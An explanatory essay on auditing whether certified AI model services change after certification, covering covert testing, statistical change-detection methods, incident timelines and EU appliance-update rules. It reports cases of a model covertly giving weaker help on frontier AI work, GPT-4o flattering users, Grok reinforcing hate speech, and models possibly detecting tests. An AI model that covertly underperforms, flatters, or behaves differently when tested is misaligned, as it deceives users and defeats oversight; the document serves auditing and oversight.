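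A more serious difficulty is that the provider may recognise the tester's traffic and give it better service. Well-known benchmark questions, a burst of requests at midnight or a certifier's credit card could all reveal the tester. The provider could then route requests from suspected accounts to the certified version and everyone else's to a cheaper one.

A provider is less likely to recognise a tester that uses shell buyers, which are people or small companies that buy access on the tester's behalf with their own addresses and payment cards. GAO used invented companies for its Energy Star investigation in 2009, and an AI tester could use real ones. The tester can also send the same new questions from a shell buyer's account and from an account that the provider knows. If only the known account receives answers that match the certified model's, the tester has evidence of special treatment.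 If both accounts receive matching answers, that is weaker evidence of equal treatment, because the provider may have recognised both.

The test questions should look like ordinary use. One source is customers who agree to share past prompts for the tester to replay. These are harder to recognise than a published test and reflect what people actually ask. The tester would have to remove names and private details, and reword the prompts enough that the provider can't match them with its logs. Few people will volunteer their dangerous requests, so the tester still has to write those.

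A panel of consenting customers could go further by asking the tester's questions from their own accounts, which would already include different regions, plans, experiments and memories. With 59 randomly chosen members, a panel would have the same 95% chance of including someone in an experiment that covers 5% of accounts. Each member could ask every question twice, with memory on and then off, so that the tester could separate the effect of a personal history from a change in the service. Volunteers wouldn't be a random sample of customers, and they shouldn't send dangerous requests that could get their accounts banned, so the tester would still need shell buyers for those requests. A model might also detect from the questions that it is being tested, whoever sends them.

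## Telling a real change from noise

Once the tester has access, they ask the certification questions again and compare the new answers with the old ones. Some answers will differ even if nobody has changed the model. A refrigerator's energy use varies slightly from run to run, but an unchanged model can answer a question correctly in the morning and wrongly in the afternoon. The tester therefore has to ask each question repeatedly to work out how much variation is normal.

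### Why an unchanged model varies

Some of the variation is deliberate. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

Pr(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being drawn at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. One different token early in a reply can change the rest of the reply.

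Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the variation. Chauvin and colleagues explain that servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different chips. When the researchers repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks, the probabilities of the possible next tokens kept fluctuating around their averages.

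The effect appears even on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. A model with a 97% chance of being right on each of four independent tries would get all four right about 89% of the time. The gap is probably wider in this test than on typical easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one model had already got wrong.

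Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly 90% of the time. A tester who asks it once this year and once next year has an 18% chance of getting one right and one wrong answer (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even if the model hasn't changed. Asking 20 times each year lets the tester compare two success rates instead of two single answers.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Most questions that customers ask have no single right answer, so the tester also needs a way to compare whole replies. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) adapts a standard statistical method, the two-sample test, for this purpose. The test can compare a host's replies with those from the official weights, or a service's replies with its own earlier ones.

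The tester first collects reference answers to a set of prompts. In the main experiments, the prompts were 25 Wikipedia snippets in five languages, each 100 characters long, which the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens. An average of ten answers per prompt gave 250 reference answers. The tester then collects 250 answers to the same prompts from the endpoint, with the same settings.

The next step is to measure the distance between the two sets. For any two answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which they have the same token. The distance is then

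(average matches between two reference answers) + (average matches between two endpoint answers) − 2 × (average matches between a reference answer and an endpoint answer)

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance should be close to zero. Suppose that, on average, two reference answers match at 20 of the 50 positions and two endpoint answers match at 24, but a reference answer and an endpoint answer match at only 18. The distance is 20 + 24 − 2 × 18 = 8.

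The tester needs a threshold to judge whether a distance of 8 is large. One way to set it is to mix the 500 answers, split them randomly into two new sets, and measure the distance again. Repeating this 1,000 times shows what distances chance alone produces. If the real distance is larger than 95% of them, the tester concludes that the endpoint differs from the reference. An unchanged model will fail this test about 5% of the time. Gao and colleagues mostly set the threshold by drawing fresh answers from the reference model, but reshuffling also works for a tester who has only saved answers.

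The power of a test is the chance that it flags a model that has changed. In simulations with five open-weight models, this test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as lower precision and watermarks (hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-written). It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It always caught swaps between unrelated models, and caught about three in four swaps between closely related Llama models.

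In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, run by nine companies, for four of Meta's Llama models. They compared each endpoint with the official weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and counted a difference only if the endpoint matched neither. They lowered the false-alarm rate to 1%, repeated each test ten times and failed an endpoint only if at least half of the repeats flagged it. Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's. Perplexity's copy of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the official weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Together AI's endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI and state that no provider saw the results before publication.

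The test doesn't establish when the 11 endpoints began to differ, so some may have done so from the first day rather than drifted.

False alarms add up when a certifier tests many versions. If 190 of 200 listed versions are unchanged, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will wrongly flag nine or ten of them a year. Repeating the test on the flagged versions would cut this to about one every two years. But a changed version would then have to fail twice to be caught, which would lower the power from 77% to about 60%.

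### What other tests need and what they miss

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the endpoint fewer requests and does more of the work on the tester's own machines. The tester sends 100 ordinary-looking prompts to the endpoint once each, and runs every prompt 100 times on the official weights. The tester scores each answer by how unexpected its tokens are under those weights, then, for each prompt, ranks the endpoint's answer among the 100 reference answers.

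If the endpoint runs the same model, its answers are equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so about ten of the 100 answers should land in each tenth. If 25 land in the most unexpected tenth, chance is a poor explanation. The rank test reliably detected hidden instructions designed to make a model ignore its safety rules, but like the other tests in the comparison, it missed eight-bit copies of the Gemma and Mistral models almost every time.

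The rank test also avoided a mistake that the two-sample test made. One host left out the space at the start of each reply, which moved every character one place. The two-sample test compares texts position by position, so it flagged the host's copy of Mistral every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the two-sample test flagged the copy about one time in five.

A third kind of test needs nothing but a large amount of text. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and measured features such as the number of words and how positive the text was. They compared the features with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative curves. If 40% of the old reviews but 55% of the new ones have fewer than 100 words, for example, the gap at that point is 15 percentage points.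 At the usual 5% false-alarm rate, the gap must exceed roughly

1.36 × √(2/n)

where n is the number of texts on each side. That is 19 points for 100 texts and 1.3 points for 22,000. This explains why the method failed when only 1% of the texts came from a different model, since replacing 1% of the texts can move the curve by at most one point. Word count did usually reveal a 2% difference with 22,000 texts. The two OpenAI models in that experiment were openly different products, so a subtle update might be harder to detect.

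The method can also detect changes that are hard to notice by reading. Dima and colleagues added a line to a Llama model's instructions that called it the "darkest and saddest" model ever but told it to ignore the description. The reviews it wrote looked normal, but 3,000 with the line and 3,000 without were enough to show that the line had made them less positive. Calling the model the "brightest and happiest" also made them less positive. The method would miss a change that doesn't affect the features it measures, such as wrong answers with the same length and tone.

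Token probabilities contain more information than the tokens themselves. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the letter "x", ask for a one-token reply and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They then compare each token's average log probability between two dates, which can detect a single step of additional training. Running the test every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the two-sample test.

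However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many hosts, return these probabilities. In more than four months of hourly checks on 189 endpoints, the researchers found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They asked four providers about some of the earlier ones. Two said they couldn't share details and two didn't reply, so the changes remain unconfirmed.

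*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* gets similar sensitivity from text alone by finding prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. At the lowest temperature, an unchanged model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model always gives the same token. The tester stores 50 answers to each of five such prompts and later collects three new answers to each. If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model's three answers to one prompt will all match one time in four, but this will happen on all five prompts only about one time in a thousand.

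The researchers monitored 53 endpoints in this way for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The host Together AI confirmed one of these changes in its public changelog. The company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral 3 14B.

These tests work best when a change affects every reply. A host can save money less visibly by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this that scores each reply with the official weights, adjusts for differences in temperature, and counts the replies that still look very unlikely. When a host swapped models on 10% of requests, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental setups, using 200 requests. In two of those setups, the company also tried adapted versions of the two-sample and rank tests. Neither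 caught any of the swaps after the company loosened their thresholds enough to accept the settings that honest hosts use.

Some newer tests identify a model from very short answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses one-token answers as a fingerprint. This can work because language models are bad at choosing at random, and different models favour different "random" numbers, for example. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares 250 replies to five prompts with stored fingerprints. It found that changed settings can trigger an alarm even when the model is the same.

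| Test | What the tester needs | Requests per test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | Saved answers or weights | 250 | 16-bit weights in place of 32-bit |
| Rank test | Weights | 100 | Eight-bit copies of some models |
| Text features | Saved answers | Thousands | A different model behind 1% of replies |
| Token probabilities | Saved probabilities | 10 or more | Changes that appear only later in a reply |
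| Near-tied prompts | Saved answers | 15 | Changes at the roughly one in four endpoints where no such prompts turned up |
| Count of unlikely replies | Weights | 200 | Some earlier versions of the same model |

The fifth probability in the chain, p₅, is the chance that a test can tell a change from noise, and it depends on the change. It is close to 100% when a host has swapped in an unrelated model, about 77% for the typical change that Gao and colleagues simulated, and little more than the false-alarm rate for some eight-bit copies.

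### How many prompts a safety test needs

A certifier may care less about whether a model's wording has changed than about whether it now gives harmful answers more often. The usual formula for comparing two rates, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the rate of harmful answers at certification, p₂ is the later rate and n is the number of prompts in each test. 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and 0.84 sets the power.

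| Harmful answers at certification | Harmful answers later | Prompts needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | about 130 |
| 2% | 4% | about 1,140 |
| 2% | 3% | about 3,800 |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | about 29,000 |

With 1,140 prompts, a rise from 2% to 4% means about 46 harmful answers instead of 23. The relative increase in the last row is much larger, at fivefold, but 29,000 tries would produce only about 15 harmful answers instead of three.

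The 1,140 prompts should all be different. Asking 114 prompts ten times each also gives 1,140 answers, but a model that refuses a request once will usually refuse it again, so the repeats add little information about how it handles requests in general. Repeats are more useful for checking whether the model's behaviour on those 114 prompts has changed.

A certifier can use fewer prompts in later tests by testing more thoroughly at the start. If it measured the original 2% rate with negligible error, a later test would need only about 600 prompts to detect a rise to 4%.

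The tester can also choose prompts that draw a harmful answer about half the time. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of a harmful answer, from 1:49 to 1:24. If the same change doubled the odds on every prompt, the rate of harmful answers on these prompts would rise from one half to two thirds. The tester could detect that with about 130 prompts, as the first row shows. This is the same idea as looking for near-tied tokens. These prompts would give early warning of a change, but the tester would still need ordinary prompts to estimate how often customers receive harmful answers.

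Sometimes the tester finds no harmful answers at all. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / n

If a model gives harmful answers at rate p, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which the rule takes as the highest plausible rate. After 200 clean answers, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. To show that it is below 0.01%, the tester would need about 30,000 clean answers. If a popular model received a million dangerous requests a month, a rate of 0.01% would still mean 100 harmful answers.

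### Detectable changes and important ones

People easily mistake a change in a model's behaviour for a loss of ability, as a public dispute in 2023 showed. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared that year's March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Performance improved on some tasks and worsened on others, according to a summary by Dima and colleagues. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers took this as proof that the model was getting worse.

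The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't. A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on this test and one that never does scores zero, although neither can tell primes from non-primes. With equal numbers of each, both would score 50%. The study also found that far less of GPT-4's code ran as delivered in June than in March, partly because the June version put formatting marks around its code, which the researchers had not removed before running it.

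The critics were right that these results didn't show a loss of ability. But a certificate covers behaviour, and a customer's software that ran GPT-4's code automatically would have stopped working. The certifier should report that the model's output has changed, then test separately whether the model has become less capable or more dangerous.

Chauvin and colleagues note that the study compared openly different versions. It therefore provided no evidence of silent changes to a fixed version. Later studies test for changes to a model whose name stays the same, and set a threshold so that the tester knows how often an unchanged model would fail. They also compare whole replies or probabilities, which can reveal a change that doesn't affect accuracy.

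These tests can be sensitive to changes that hardly matter. A host that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit weights may fail a sameness check even if customers get equally good answers. For the Llama endpoints, Gao and colleagues found that the statistical distance between two services' outputs was only moderately linked to the difference in their scores on programming problems, accounting for about 39% of the variation.

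Asking more questions can lead to more false alarms. When Lu and colleagues compared honest coding services with a single default setting, their test wrongly flagged 24% of them on average. With four times as much data, it wrongly flagged 37%, because the extra data made harmless differences in settings easier to detect. Checking each service against every permitted setting prevented this.

A dangerous change can also pass a test of whether a model is still the same. Lu and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3.5-27B that had been altered to no longer tend to refuse harmful requests. After they adjusted the two-sample test to accept every permitted setting, it did worse than chance at picking out the altered model. Giving the model a few hundred harmful requests would probably have exposed the change.

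Rare behaviour is even harder to detect. If a model gives dangerous help in one answer in 10,000, a tester who runs 1,140 prompts has only an 11% chance of seeing it at all.

Testing whether a model's outputs have changed can sometimes reveal a dangerous change without eliciting any dangerous answers. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on computer code and could detect the change from its continuations of Wikipedia articles. Training a model to behave badly in rare situations might similarly alter its outputs elsewhere. But if a provider only loosens the filter on chemistry questions, the model's other answers will stay the same, so the tester has to ask about chemistry to detect the change.

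The certifier should therefore decide before testing how large a change would matter. Suppose it chooses a rise of two percentage points in harmful answers. It then calculates a 95% confidence interval for the rise and checks where the interval lies:

| Prompts on each side | Harmful answers at certification | Harmful answers later | Estimated rise, in percentage points (95% interval) | Conclusion |
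|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 8 | 2.0 (−1.3 to 5.3) | Too few prompts to tell |
| 1,140 | 23 | 30 | 0.6 (−0.6 to 1.9) | No important rise |
| 20,000 | 400 | 480 | 0.4 (0.1 to 0.7) | A real rise, but too small to matter |
| 1,140 | 23 | 69 | 4.0 (2.4 to 5.6) | An important rise |

Neither of the first two rows shows a statistically significant change, but only the second is good evidence that the model is still acceptable. A certifier that passed every model without a significant change would reward small tests, because they seldom find one. Requiring the whole interval to lie below two points avoids this. The right margin depends on the harm, since two points may be tolerable for rude replies but far too much for help with weapons.

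### What the certifier must keep

All of these comparisons need a record of the model at certification. The certifier should keep every prompt and the exact text of every answer, including spaces and formatting. It should also keep the settings used, such as the temperature, reasoning effort, length limit and system prompt, along with the date and the type of account. If the service returns token probabilities, the certifier should save those too, because nobody can reconstruct them from the text.

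The record should cover each configuration that the certificate permits. Lu and colleagues used nine for Qwen3.5-27B. With that many, ten answers to each of 1,140 prompts would make 102,600 answers, or about 300 megabytes of text at 3,000 characters each. The main experiments in *API-TAIL* used 143,955 replies and cost only about $30 in fees, although the models were small and the replies fairly short. Long answers from an expensive model would cost far more.

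The certifier should collect some of the reference answers twice, a few days apart. The difference between the two batches shows how much the service varies when nothing has changed, including variation from chips and server load that might not appear in a single session.

A tester who relies on saved answers can use only the prompts that the certifier used. A provider that learned those prompts could store the certified model's answers and replay them. The certifier should ask many more prompts than one test needs and hold some back for later years. It should use anonymous accounts even at certification, because the provider processes every prompt then.

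Weights are a better record because the certifier can run them on new prompts at any time. If the model is open-weight, the certifier can download them. The maker of a closed model would have to deposit a copy, and may refuse because a leak would expose its most valuable asset. The certifier also needs the model's serving software and chat template. The exact chip may matter less. When Zhu and colleagues ran three models on two kinds of chip, their rank test flagged a difference in under 10% of trials.

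If nobody kept a record, a tester can still check whether the model meets the standard today, but usually can't tell whether a failure is new. Published benchmark scores are a weak substitute because they depend heavily on the set-up. Sometimes researchers have saved suitable answers for another purpose. For example, Gao and colleagues released a million completions from five models, which a later tester could use as a reference for those models. If the provider still sells the original snapshot, the tester can compare it with the current product, provided the snapshot's serving stack hasn't changed.

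Comparing several hosts of the same model can show that one differs from the rest, but the rest may be the ones that changed. Apart from this comparison, the tester can only start a record now. If the model was certified in January and the record begins in September, next year's test can reveal changes made since September, but any earlier changes will be part of the baseline.

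## A yearly test and changes that come and go

Saved answers do not help catch a change that ends before the test. The fourth probability in the chain, p₄, is the chance that a change is live on the day of the test. For the best-documented incidents of 2025 and 2026, p₄ would have been between 0.2% and 12%.

### How long a change has to last

Suppose a change is live for d days, and the tester runs one short test on a random day of the year. The chance that the test falls within the change is

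P(live) = d / 365

For a change that lasts four days this is 1.1%, and for one that lasts 90 days it is 25%. If the tester instead runs k tests, spaced evenly through the year, the chance is

P(live) = min(1, k × d / 365)

Monthly tests therefore coincide with a four-day change 13% of the time and never miss one that lasts longer than a month.

A test always reaches a permanent change eventually, provided the model stays on sale, but customers have to live with the change until then. The change is equally likely to begin at any point between two tests, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval:

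average delay = 365 / (2k) days

That is about 183 days with yearly tests and 15 days with monthly tests. Six months is a large part of the 14 months for which Anthropic typically sells a snapshot.

A provider can learn the schedule if the tests are evenly spaced. If the tester instead picks a random day in each calendar year, two consecutive tests can be a day apart or almost two years apart, and the average delay rises to seven months. The extra month seems acceptable if it means the provider can't predict the date.

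All of this applies only to versions the certifier has selected for testing. If it samples 10% of versions each year, the chance that it tests a given version during a four-day change is about 0.1%.

### Nine changes and how people found them

The dates below come from the companies' own accounts. They run from the start of each rollout to the end of the repair.

| Change | Live | Days | Chance that a yearly test coincides | What exposed it |
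|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | April 24–29, 2025 | 5 | 1.4% | User feedback and usage data |
| Grok posts antisemitic replies | July 7–8, 2025 | 0.7 | 0.2% | Its public replies |
| Claude Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers | August 5–September 16, 2025 | 42 | 11.5% | User reports |
| Claude Sonnet 4 produces stray characters | August 25–September 2, 2025 | 8 | 2.2% | User reports |
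| Claude Haiku 3.5 picks the wrong words | August 25–September 4, 2025 | 10 | 2.7% | Investigation after user reports |
| GPT-5.2 thinks for less time than the customer chose | January 10–February 4, 2026 | 25 | 6.8% | Not disclosed |
| Claude Code reasons less by default | March 4–April 7, 2026 | 34 | 9.3% | User reports |
| Claude Code forgets its earlier reasoning | March 26–April 10, 2026 | 15 | 4.1% | User reports |
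| Claude Code gets an instruction to be less wordy | April 16–20, 2026 | 4 | 1.1% | Wider tests after user reports |

The average duration is 16 days, so yearly tests of all these products would have coincided with about 4% of the changes.

OpenAI attributes GPT-4o's flattery to several training changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Before launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in a small trial liked it. The company did not say what share of users were affected, but GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and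 destructive ideas.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the Grok chatbot on the social network X. In July 2025 an update accidentally restored old instructions telling Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that this led Grok to reinforce hate speech in the same thread. The update was live for 16 hours, so a yearly test had about a one in 550 chance of coinciding with it. xAI gave no share of users either, but Grok's replies were public, and the company noticed them the next morning.

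Anthropic's routing fault lasted longest, but a test run while it was active could easily have missed it. The fault initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for very long inputs. If a tester had sent 1,140 separate prompts in mid-August, about nine would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if all nine answers had been bad, the score would have fallen by less than a percentage point. The fault became much more common on August 29, after a routine change to the way servers shared traffic. In the worst hour, about 180 of the 1,140 prompts would have gone to the wrong servers.

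The share of requests sent to the wrong type of server also varied by seller. Anthropic reports that it never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some customers were affected much more than others. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

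The Claude Code changes of 2026 show how specific a test might have to be. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the forgetting began only after a customer left a session idle for over an hour, after which the software deleted older reasoning at every turn. A tester who asked 1,000 questions in fresh sessions on April 1 would have tested the faulty product without triggering the fault. Testing through the API would have missed all three changes, because none of them affected it.

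Customers easily noticed that something was wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that some cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD complained that Claude Code was "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Working out why was harder. The changes affected different customers at different times, and Anthropic took over a week to confirm what caused the forgetting.

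OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* say that on January 10 the company shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time on two settings because users preferred faster answers, and unintentionally shortened it on a third, "Extended". The mistake could affect only people who had asked for longer thinking.

People also find changes by reading documents and logs. In February 2025, X users found an instruction in Grok's published system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and blamed an employee, according to Fortune (2025). But publishing the prompt helps only if it includes everything the model receives, and the instructions that caused the July incident came in through a separate piece of code.

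A programmer using OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex noticed that the service felt different, then found the name of an older model, GPT-5.2, in his logs (*GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company sends requests it considers a high cybersecurity risk to GPT-5.2, which is less capable. A tester who asks only harmless questions might never trigger the switch.

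In June 2026 critics found a passage in Anthropic's safety documentation saying that Claude Fable 5 would covertly give less effective help with building frontier language models. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, 1,140 ordinary prompts would have a 29% chance of including at least one affected request. The limits had been in place since launch, so they were not drift. After protests, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*; Willison, 2026).

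### Testing more often

More frequent tests help, but the gain depends on how long changes last:

| Tests a year | Chance of coinciding with a 16-hour change | With a four-day change | With a 25-day change | Average delay for a permanent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 6.8% | 183 days |
| 4 | 0.7% | 4.4% | 27% | 46 days |
| 12 | 2.2% | 13% | 82% | 15 days |
| 52 | 9.5% | 57% | 100% | 3.5 days |
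| 365 | 67% | 100% | 100% | half a day |

Monthly tests would be much better than yearly ones at detecting changes like the reduced thinking time in GPT-5.2, but even weekly tests would nearly always come too late to detect changes as brief as Grok's.

Full evaluations are too expensive to repeat this often. At $100,000 each, monthly evaluations would cost $1.2 million a year for each version. The certifier could instead run a cheap daily screen of perhaps 100 short questions, and run the full evaluation only once a year and whenever the screen finds something. At a cent a question, daily screening of 200 versions would cost $73,000 a year.

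### False alarms and running totals

A daily screen produces many more false alarms than a yearly test. If the certifier treats a result as suspicious when an unchanged model would produce it only 5% of the time, each unchanged model will still cause

365 × 0.05 ≈ 18

false alarms a year. With 200 versions that makes 3,650, or ten every day, and the staff would soon stop taking them seriously.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses small changes. Suppose the model normally gets 10 of the 100 questions wrong, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 3, and a fault raises the average to 13. If the certifier sets the threshold high enough that a false alarm comes once in 930 days, the test will take about 52 days on average to detect the fault.

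A running-total alarm, known as CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), uses the same daily results more efficiently. Each day the tester adds the number of errors above normal, minus a small allowance, to a running total that can't fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − σ/2)

Here xₜ is the number of errors on day t, μ is the normal average and σ is the standard deviation. In the example, the tester subtracts 11.5 from each day's errors. The allowance of half a standard deviation makes the total drift back towards zero while the model is unchanged. Testers commonly raise the alarm when the total exceeds 5σ, which is 15 here.

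Suppose the fault begins on day 1:

| Day | Errors | Added to the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 14 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 11 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 15 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 13 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 16 | 4.5 | 12.0 |
| 7 | 12 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 14 | 2.5 | 15.0 |
| 9 | 13 | 1.5 | 16.5 (alarm) |

No single day was very unusual, since an unchanged model would make 16 or more errors about one day in 25. But nine days averaging more than 13 errors are hard to explain by chance.

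If the daily results follow a bell curve, this alarm goes off falsely about once every 930 days and detects a rise from 10 errors to 13 after about ten days on average. The strict daily test had the same false-alarm rate but took 52 days to detect that rise. For 200 unchanged versions, the running totals would produce about 78 false alarms a year. The certifier could follow up each alarm with a larger test that has a 5% false-alarm rate, which would reduce the false alarms to about four a year. At $2,000 each, the follow-ups would cost about $156,000 a year. Even with the daily screens added, the total is less than the $400,000 needed to run the larger test once a year on every version.

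A running total is slow to catch small faults that soon disappear. To set off the alarm within four days, a fault must raise the average number of errors from 10 to just over 15. Anthropic's routing fault would almost never have set off the alarm in its early weeks, because misrouting 0.8% of requests adds less than one error in 100, which is below the allowance. The certifier should keep μ fixed at the level measured at certification, so that a gradual decline doesn't change the baseline.

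The screen also has to run where the faults occur. After the 2025 incidents, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. The faults in spring 2026 were in Claude Code, so to catch them a certifier's screen would have had to run through the app, with sessions occasionally left idle for an hour.

### Retesting after each update

The certifier could test after each update the provider declares, instead of on a schedule. Between January 20 and May 31, 2026, OpenAI's release notes listed six changes to ChatGPT's everyday "Instant" model. Two introduced a new model, and four adjusted the existing one, including its system prompt. At that rate, the certifier would run about 17 retests a year on this one product. The yearly cost would be about $33,000 with the $2,000 check or $1.7 million with full evaluations.

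Retesting models after public announcements of changes would have been useful in few of the nine cases above. Anthropic did tell users when it lowered Claude Code's reasoning setting. The instruction to be less wordy came with the launch of Claude Opus 4.7, which would have triggered a retest anyway. OpenAI did not proactively announce the April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it disclosed the reduction in GPT-5.2's Extended thinking only when it corrected the mistake.

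A certificate could require providers to declare every change, which would have covered the change to GPT-4o. It's harder to see how this would work for server faults, because Anthropic's bugs came from ordinary deployments and a routine load-balancing change, and a large provider makes such changes all the time. It would be sensible to run a short automatic check after each deployment and a longer test after any change to the weights, system prompt or default settings.

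The retest would also have to take place before most customers receive the update, since a test that takes a week can't stop a four-day fault. Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and gradually release changes that might reduce the model's intelligence. Even a well-timed test can still miss a fault if its questions are wrong. The company had already tested the wordiness instruction for several weeks without finding a problem, and only a wider set of evaluations, run after the complaints, showed a 3% drop in one of them.

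### Proof of which weights are running

A provider could also prove that it is running the certified weights. At certification, the certifier computes a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if even one number changes. When the provider later loads the model, a secure part of the chip computes the hash again and signs it with a key that the provider can't extract. A customer's software then checks the signature and compares the two hashes. This process, called remote attestation, doesn't require the provider to show anyone the weights.

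None of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offers such proof. If OpenAI had offered it in April 2025, customers could have detected the new GPT-4o from its first reply, without having to notice the flattery. But the proof would have to accompany every reply, because otherwise a provider could provide proof for one server and send most of its traffic to another.

Of the nine changes, only GPT-4o's altered the weights. A proof covering only the weights would have stayed valid through the other eight. The proof could also cover the serving software, system prompt and settings, but then every deployment, even a harmless one, would change the hash. For the compiler bug that affected Claude Haiku 3.5, this broader proof would have shown only that Anthropic had installed new code. Attestation is therefore best used to rule out a substituted model and to show when the certifier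 needs to retest to measure what a change did.

### How EU law treats updates to appliances

Software updates can also change televisions after they are sold. Article 6 of the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/2021* (2019), which covers electronic displays, limits these updates. An update may not worsen the product's energy consumption, or any other value the maker declared, unless the user explicitly agrees beforehand. Even with the user's agreement, an update may never make the product fail the energy requirements that applied when the maker declared that it complied.

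Suppose a television may use at most 80 watts and its maker declares that it uses 70. An update that raises consumption to 75 watts is legal only if the owner agrees first, while one that raises it to 85 watts is illegal even if every owner agrees. If an owner refuses an update, the maker may not change that television's performance.

The article specifies that any comparison must use the same test standard as the original declaration, so the maker can't excuse a higher reading by switching to a more favourable test.

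The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2021/341* (2021) restated the limits on updates for displays almost word for word and put the same text into the rules for household refrigerators, light sources, dishwashers and washing machines, but not into the rules for servers. British law has kept these limits for displays, and *Circumvention and software updates*, a British provision on washing machines, also forbids updates that worsen a declared value unless the user consents.

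An equivalent rule for AI would first need declared values. A provider would publish, for example, how often the certified model gave harmful answers and how many programming tasks it completed, and the certifier would keep the test to repeat later. The list should be short, because with 20 unrelated measures and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, an update that changed nothing would appear to worsen at least one 64% of the time. The rule would therefore also need a minimum size for a decline to count.

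Consent to an update is harder to arrange for an AI model than for a television, because the update takes place on the provider's machines. To let customers refuse it, the provider has to keep the old version running. Some providers already do this for a limited time. When OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default in May 2026, paying customers could keep the previous model for three months, but other users could not. A rule could require a similar period for everyone, though the old model would then occupy chips that could otherwise serve the new one.

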